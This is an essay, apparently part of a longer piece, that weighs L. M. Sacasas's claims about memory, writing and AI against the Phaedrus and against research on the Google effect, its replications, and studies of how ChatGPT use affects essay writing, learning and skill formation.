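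Socrates seems to have cared most about what happens to the learner. He compares teaching to farming in a passage quoted by DeLong (2025) in *Is Writing → Dialoguing :: Grunt-Programming → Vibe-Coding?* A sensible farmer plants the seeds he cares about at the right time and is content to wait seven months for them to bear fruit. If the father has ChatGPT interview him about his daughter and then writes the toast himself, the conversation may do him some of the good that Socrates expected from a teacher. But if he asks for a finished toast, it makes little difference that he could have questioned it.

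Charles Ess took the title of his 2026 chapter on the *Phaedrus* and AI, "The Gardens of Letters," from the same passage, in which Socrates calls writing a garden of letters. Ess reads the dialogue as a story about growing up, with an ending that returns to its beginning. He thinks Plato wants people to understand the strengths and limits of speech and writing so they can use each where appropriate, in pursuit of practical wisdom and a good life. Ess extends this to LLMs, including their use in teaching. Sacasas was close to this view in December 2024, when he called the limits of delegation "matters of practical wisdom," but by June 2026 he had much less faith in using AI well.

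### What the 2026 essays add

In *Your AI Is Not a Tool*, Sacasas argues that AI is an environment that changes people however carefully they use it. He thinks twenty years of smartphones and social media should have taught us this. He also cites a reader at a company of 600,000 people who says that the teams using AI most carefully are losing the ability to tell a good option from a merely safe one, though he admits that this is anecdotal. If he is right, his earlier distinction between emails and toasts protects people less than it seemed to, because someone who hands over every email is already living in that environment when they have a wedding toast to write.

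Sacasas (2026) says more about knowing in *AI Is Not Conscious, But It Is Becoming Our Unconscious*, published the same month. He starts from the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead's claim that civilization advances as people can do more things without thinking about them. Sacasas agrees that athletes need to drill a movement until it becomes automatic. But an athlete who had a machine do the drills would never learn to play well. This is a good argument for keeping some things in internal memory, where they can support a harder task. It also casts doubt on the idea that dull writing can safely be left to the machine, because some of it may be practice for harder writing, as thirty years of writing his own letters would make the toast easier for a father to write.

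Sacasas then returns to external memory, saying that AI systems act out of "the externalized storehouses of our personal and collective memory". The media theorist Gregory Ulmer had hoped that the internet would let people examine the largely forgotten culture that formed them. Sacasas thinks chatbots do the opposite, because they put a smooth conversation between people and the archive. He thinks this gives people a false clarity and keeps them from staying long with their own ignorance. His view is close to Thamus's complaint about readers who think themselves wise, but he presents it as an intuition he is trying out and gives no evidence. A chatbot can also give its sources or point out what someone has missed, so much must depend on how companies design it and what people ask.

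### Superintelligence

In 2024 Sacasas said, without giving reasons, that "breathless agitation" about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and threats to human survival was misguided. He does not seem to have changed his mind. In an essay for the magazine *Comment*, whose opening appears in RealClearReligion's *AI as Christian Heresy* (2026), he writes that utopian hopes and apocalyptic fears make it hard to think clearly about AI. In June 2026 he quoted the writer Erik Hoel, who thinks a focus on superintelligence may miss a subtler danger, the loss of conscious supervision over how civilization runs.

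In 2024, Sacasas described LLMs as systems that predict which words should follow others. By late 2026, AI systems could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and had solved famous open problems in mathematics. His argument about memory doesn't depend on dismissing AI, because AI could threaten human survival and also leave people with less to say.

### Restocking the mind

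Sacasas suggests that people "deliberately re-source" their minds by putting back some of what they have left to external memory, so that they can find their own words with confidence. He wants them to choose what they remember as carefully as they choose what appears in their feeds. He gives no reading list or method.

The work would be slow, and nobody could do it in the week before a wedding, since a person would have to learn many things before knowing what use they might be. Memory alone would probably not be enough, because someone can know many poems and still freeze in front of a blank page. They would also have to practise by writing birthday cards and letters, where it is easiest to let the machine help.

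In June 2026 Sacasas called for people to train their perception through a new asceticism, an idea he takes from Illich's late work, though he does not say what the exercises would be. His proposal is hard to reconcile with his claim that AI changes even its most careful users. If discipline can protect people's perception, careful use should offer some protection too.

Sacasas also has a simpler reason for making the effort, which is that people should pursue knowledge and use language because it brings them joy, whether or not a machine can do it better. Aircraft fly faster than the swallow-tailed kite, he observes in *Do Not Resign From Life*, but that gives the bird no reason to stop flying. He told Sam Pressler much the same, quoting G. K. Chesterton's remark that anything worth doing is worth doing badly. No parent given a child's rough drawing of the living room would tell her that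 she could have used an image generator. The father, then, has to give his own toast, which may well be worse than ChatGPT's, and trust that his daughter would rather hear it.

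## Do experiments on memory and AI use support him?

In 2011 the psychologists Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published four experiments on memory in *Science*. They reported that people who expect to be able to look something up remember less of the information itself, which became known as the Google effect. It is an example of what psychologists call cognitive offloading, using an outside aid, such as a shopping list, to reduce the mental work of a task. Nobody in the experiments used a search engine, but journalists have often cited the paper as proof that search engines weaken memory.

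### The four experiments

One experiment tested what comes to mind when people don't know an answer, rather than how well they remember. Its 69 participants answered easy or hard trivia questions, such as whether Benjamin Franklin gave piano lessons. They then saw words in red or blue and pressed a key to show the color. People tend to do this more slowly when a word is already on their minds, because its meaning distracts them. After the hard questions, participants took 712 milliseconds on average for computer words, such as "modem," and 591 for other words. The researchers concluded that not knowing an answer makes people think of computers.

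The other three experiments did test memory. In the one that matters most for Sacasas, 60 people read 40 trivia statements, such as that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain, and typed them into a computer. Half believed the computer would save what they typed, and half believed it would erase their typing. When they later wrote down the statements they remembered, those who expected their typing to be erased recalled about 30%, and those who expected it to be saved recalled about 20%. Asking people to memorize the statements made no significant difference.

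Another 28 people had to recognize statements instead of recalling them. They correctly judged 93% of the statements they thought the computer had erased, and 85% to 88% of those they thought it had saved.

Finally, 32 people typed statements that the computer saved in folders with dull names such as "Facts" and "Items." They recalled 23% of the statements but could name the right folder for 49%. The popular idea that we now remember where to find things instead of the things themselves comes from this result. But the researchers gave participants a hint for the folders, by asking where the statement about the ostrich was, and none for the statements, which they admitted made the comparison unequal. In *Internet use, users, and cognition*, Nagam (2023) gave 22 middle-school pupils hints for both. The pupils recalled 31% of the statements and 35% of the folders, which is not a significant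 difference. The study was very small, but the hints probably explain much of the original gap.

### What happened when others repeated them

The color-naming result did not replicate. In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (2018), Camerer, Dreber and colleagues reported repeating 21 experiments. Thirteen gave a significant result in the same direction as the original, but the color-naming test did not. Its original effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.37. With 234 new participants, it shrank to 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

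Sparrow did not answer the team's questions before the replication, but she objected afterwards. She pointed out that her participants had held a new six-digit number in mind for each word, while the replication's participants kept the same number throughout. She also thought that words she had chosen in 2006, such as "Altavista," were out of date. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”* (Hesselmann, 2020) addressed both objections and still found no effect. The results from 89 participants in Germany were five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. Yet 73% of those who answered a question about their habits said they would look up a hard question online. People can evidently depend on the internet without the word "Google" slowing them down. *No evidence for priming computer terms and question difficulty*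 (Shaw, 2022) also failed to replicate the effect.

These failures don't count against the finding about saved and erased statements, because Camerer's team never tried to replicate it. Their rule was to repeat only the first experiment with a significant effect in each paper.

Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, found the effect in two experiments, but it depended on whether participants could trust the saving process. According to The Hechinger Report, participants first took a practice quiz in which they could consult what they had saved. They remembered saved statements less well than deleted ones when the practice showed that saving worked, but not when it showed that saving was unreliable.

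McGill University's *Digital Amnesia Has Been Exaggerated* treats this as suspicious on the grounds that the original study had no practice round, but the recognition experiment in that study did have one. Schooler and Storm also compared practice that built trust with practice that destroyed it, which shows that trust matters but doesn't show that people need to practise first. Most people trust their phones to keep a contact list, so this condition is often met in daily life.

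Nagam found the effect too, among 20 pupils, who recalled about 25% of the statements they thought would be erased and 14% of the others. In another study, *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*, people chose which word pairs to save and recalled the unsaved pairs better, but they may have saved the pairs that were harder to remember. Likewise, someone who notices how little they remember of what is on their phone may have put it there because it was hard to remember.

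Gong and Yang's meta-analysis, *Google effects on memory* (2024), combined the results of 35 studies with 30,889 participants and described the overall effect as moderate. The average difference was 0.39 standard deviations in studies of behaviour, which is fairly small, and 0.91 in studies of people's confidence in their own minds. These averages are less useful than they could be because Gong and Yang counted very different things as Google effects. One of the studies was about reading from screens instead of paper, and another was about video analysis in physics lessons. Gong and Yang also conclude that the effect is stronger on phones than on computers and weaker in people who know more, but they report no analysis that compares these groups. The second conclusion would support Sacasas, but he would be unwise to rely on it without that analysis.

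Saving can also help memory. *Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory* (2021) confirmed in three experiments Storm and Stone's earlier finding that people learn new material better after saving the old. In one of the three, people also remembered the saved words less well. Saving one thing may therefore help a person learn the next, but whether that is worth remembering the first less well depends on what the two things are.

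### Why Sacasas is unimpressed

In *How to Think About Memory and Technology*, Sacasas answered an article by the psychologist Salma Noreen. Her article began with two alarming studies, one of which reported that the internet was causing "digital amnesia." According to McGill University, that term comes from Kaspersky Lab, a cybersecurity firm that had surveyed people about how much they relied on their devices and whether they used antivirus software, which the firm sells. Noreen then offered the reassuring view that people are adapting by remembering only what will no longer be available and giving priority to where information is over the information itself.

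Sacasas calls this conclusion "banal," though not incorrect. It amounts to saying that people don't remember what they see no need to remember. He could have criticized it more strongly. In the experiment with typed statements, people also forgot roughly 70% of what they believed they would never see again, and the evidence about location depends heavily on those unequal hints.

His main objection is that such studies treat every memory as a separate fact, like a quiz answer. He thinks the researchers either don't know the difference between having a text by heart and knowing how to find it, or leave it out on purpose. His objection seems right. A person who forgets that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain has lost almost nothing, so an experiment on facts like that can't show that losing a psalm or a poem is harmless.

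If trivia is too unlike the memories Sacasas cares about to show that they are safe, it can't show that they are in danger either. People may look up a telephone code and still learn their favourite songs by heart. The experiments also measured memory soon after people had typed the statements, while Sacasas is worried about what happens to someone over decades.

### Knowledge and thinking

Some research comes closer to what Sacasas believes. He cites the cognitive scientist Daniel Willingham against the idea that schools can teach critical thinking as a general skill and leave the facts to Google. In a passage that Krycho reproduces from Sacasas, Willingham concludes that "critical thinking processes are tied to background knowledge," so pupils need to acquire both together. For example, someone who reads that a new drug halves the risk of a disease might know to ask how large the original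 risk was, but they will find it hard to judge the answer without knowing how common the disease is or what other drugs do.

This supports Sacasas's view of why knowledge matters, but it doesn't show that people who use search engines end up knowing less, since they may learn from what they find.

Puddifoot and O'Donnell try to supply that missing step. They say the brain updates memories, as well as linking them and keeping what they have in common. Recalling a memory makes it briefly changeable, so new information can alter it. A student who learned about populism from one country, then studies another, may revise what they thought about the first, whereas a saved note about the first country stays the same until someone edits it.

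They also compare memory with machine learning. A program that learns every detail of its training examples may do badly on new ones, because it has learned coincidental details along with the pattern. Programmers call this overfitting. A perfect record of every lecture might be a poor guide to the subject for a similar reason. They admit, though, that nobody knows how the brain forms general ideas at the level of neurons.

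Their argument also requires that students who rely on devices keep less in memory, and for this they cite the 2011 Google effect paper. So the best scientific case for Sacasas's view rests partly on the same trivia statements that he considers irrelevant. They also need the effect to hold for course material that a student is trying to understand, which is a much bigger claim than that people forget trivia. They do allow that devices can help, for instance when a student occasionally uses one to refresh a memory.

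Benjamin Storm, who worked on the replication with Schooler, holds a similar view. He told UC Santa Cruz (2018) that people who get used to Google retrieve less from their own memories and "lose the opportunity to create deeper, higher-level learning structures." This is an informed opinion, but his experiments with saved files did not measure such structures. Giebl suggests in a dissertation that it helps to try to think of an answer before searching for it. People who did so remembered what they found better, and also remembered more of what they had learned earlier. On this evidence, people can keep using search engines and avoid at least some of the harm to memory.

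Oakley, Johnston and colleagues (2025) extend the case to AI in *The Memory Paradox*. They argue from existing research, mostly in neuroscience, and did not run an experiment. They point out that remembering that an AI can explain photosynthesis does not activate the same brain networks as remembering how plants turn sunlight into energy. They think people need the second kind of memory to judge an AI's answers. This is plausible and close to Thamus's distinction between memory and reminding.

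They are less convincing about intelligence tests. Scores rose for decades, then levelled off or fell in several rich countries. They think less memorization and more reliance on devices contributed. But schools, families and much else changed in those years too, so we can't tell from the timing alone how much of the fall came from relying on devices.

### Essays written with ChatGPT

The best-known experiment on AI and memory is by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, who published *Your Brain on ChatGPT* in 2025. They asked 54 people, mostly students, to write short essays in three sessions. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third used neither. The researchers recorded the participants' brain activity as they wrote, using electrical measurements, and questioned them afterwards.

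After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not quote a sentence from the essay they had just handed in, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. The ChatGPT users also felt less strongly that the essays were their own and showed the weakest connections between brain regions.

The failure to quote bears most directly on Sacasas's belief that finding words forms what a person thinks, since people who had struggled over a sentence would probably remember some of it. But the result is less surprising than it sounds, because someone who pastes in a paragraph has not written it, and few people can quote an email that a colleague drafted for them. Being able to quote also doesn't show whether a person has thought about the subject, since a writer may forget every sentence and still have changed their mind.

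People in the search engine group could look up whatever they liked, and they quoted their essays about as well as people who had no help. That makes it harder to blame external memory in general, and who wrote the sentences seems to matter more.

Milos Stankovic and colleagues published a comment criticizing the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings and the way the paper reported its results. In a fourth session, 18 of the participants returned and swapped conditions. Former ChatGPT users, now writing alone, showed weaker brain connections than people who had written alone before. The researchers suggested that using ChatGPT had built up a "cognitive debt," but the former ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the others had already practised it three times. Weaker connections are also hard to interpret, since they may mean that a person is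 learning less or that the task has become easier.

### Learning with AI

Other studies have tested what people know later, which is a better measure than brain activity. In *ChatGPT as a Cognitive Crutch* (2025), André Barcaui assigned 120 undergraduates to study with or without ChatGPT and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. Those who had used ChatGPT scored 57.5%, and the others scored 68.5%. The delay makes this loss more relevant to Sacasas than a result from the same afternoon would be. But the test covered course material and didn't measure whether the students had more to say.

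In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot and solved 48% more of the practice problems than students who had only their books and notes. On a later exam without the chatbot, they did 17% worse than those students. Others practised with a version that offered hints and tried not to give away the answer. They did far better on the practice problems than the students with only books and notes, and about as well on the exam.

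In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found something similar among adults. They asked 52 programmers to complete a task with a software library that was new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who could not. But people who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do well, while those who just had it write the code did not.

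AI can also improve learning. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025), Greg Kestin and colleagues compared an AI tutor with a well-taught physics class at Harvard. The 194 students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in less time. The researchers had designed it to take students through one step at a time. They tested the students soon afterwards, so the study didn't measure how much they remembered a month later.

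These results fit Krakauer's distinction, which Sacasas praised, between tools that improve people's own abilities and tools that help only while in use. They fit less well with Sacasas's 2026 claim that AI changes people however carefully they use it, because the students who got hints instead of answers and the programmers who asked for explanations seem to have avoided most of the harm. Sacasas could reply that we can learn little from a few hours with a tutor about living among such machines for twenty years, and no experiment has lasted nearly that long.

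### What else an experiment could test

Researchers have so far tested only the most ordinary part of Sacasas's argument, that people tend to remember less of what they leave to a machine. The evidence for this is fairly good, at least when people trust the machine or let it do the work they were supposed to learn from. His more distinctive claim is that people with little in memory feel unable to express themselves and so turn to an LLM. That claim could be tested, but nobody seems to have done it.

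A researcher might pay half of a large group to spend a year learning poems, speeches and stories by heart, and pay the other half to spend the same hours on something equally demanding, such as chess. Everyone would then give a toast for a friend, with ChatGPT available. If Sacasas is right, the memorisers should feel more confident and use ChatGPT less. If they felt more confident but didn't use it less, or if people who had spent the year practising speaking instead did just as well, he would have to change his account.

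His idea that finding words changes what people think is easier to study. Researchers could ask people to describe their feelings about a friend, have some write a toast to that friend themselves and others edit an LLM's draft, and then ask again a week later. If only the writers' descriptions changed, that would support him. It would not show that the change was for the better, since people can also talk themselves into mistaken views.

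Other parts of his argument are value judgments. An experiment might show that someone who knows twenty psalms by heart recognizes more allusions in English poetry, and that learning them took two hundred hours, but it could not show whether that was a good use of the time. Nor could it settle whether a father owes his daughter a wedding toast in his own words, even if every guest preferred one written by ChatGPT.
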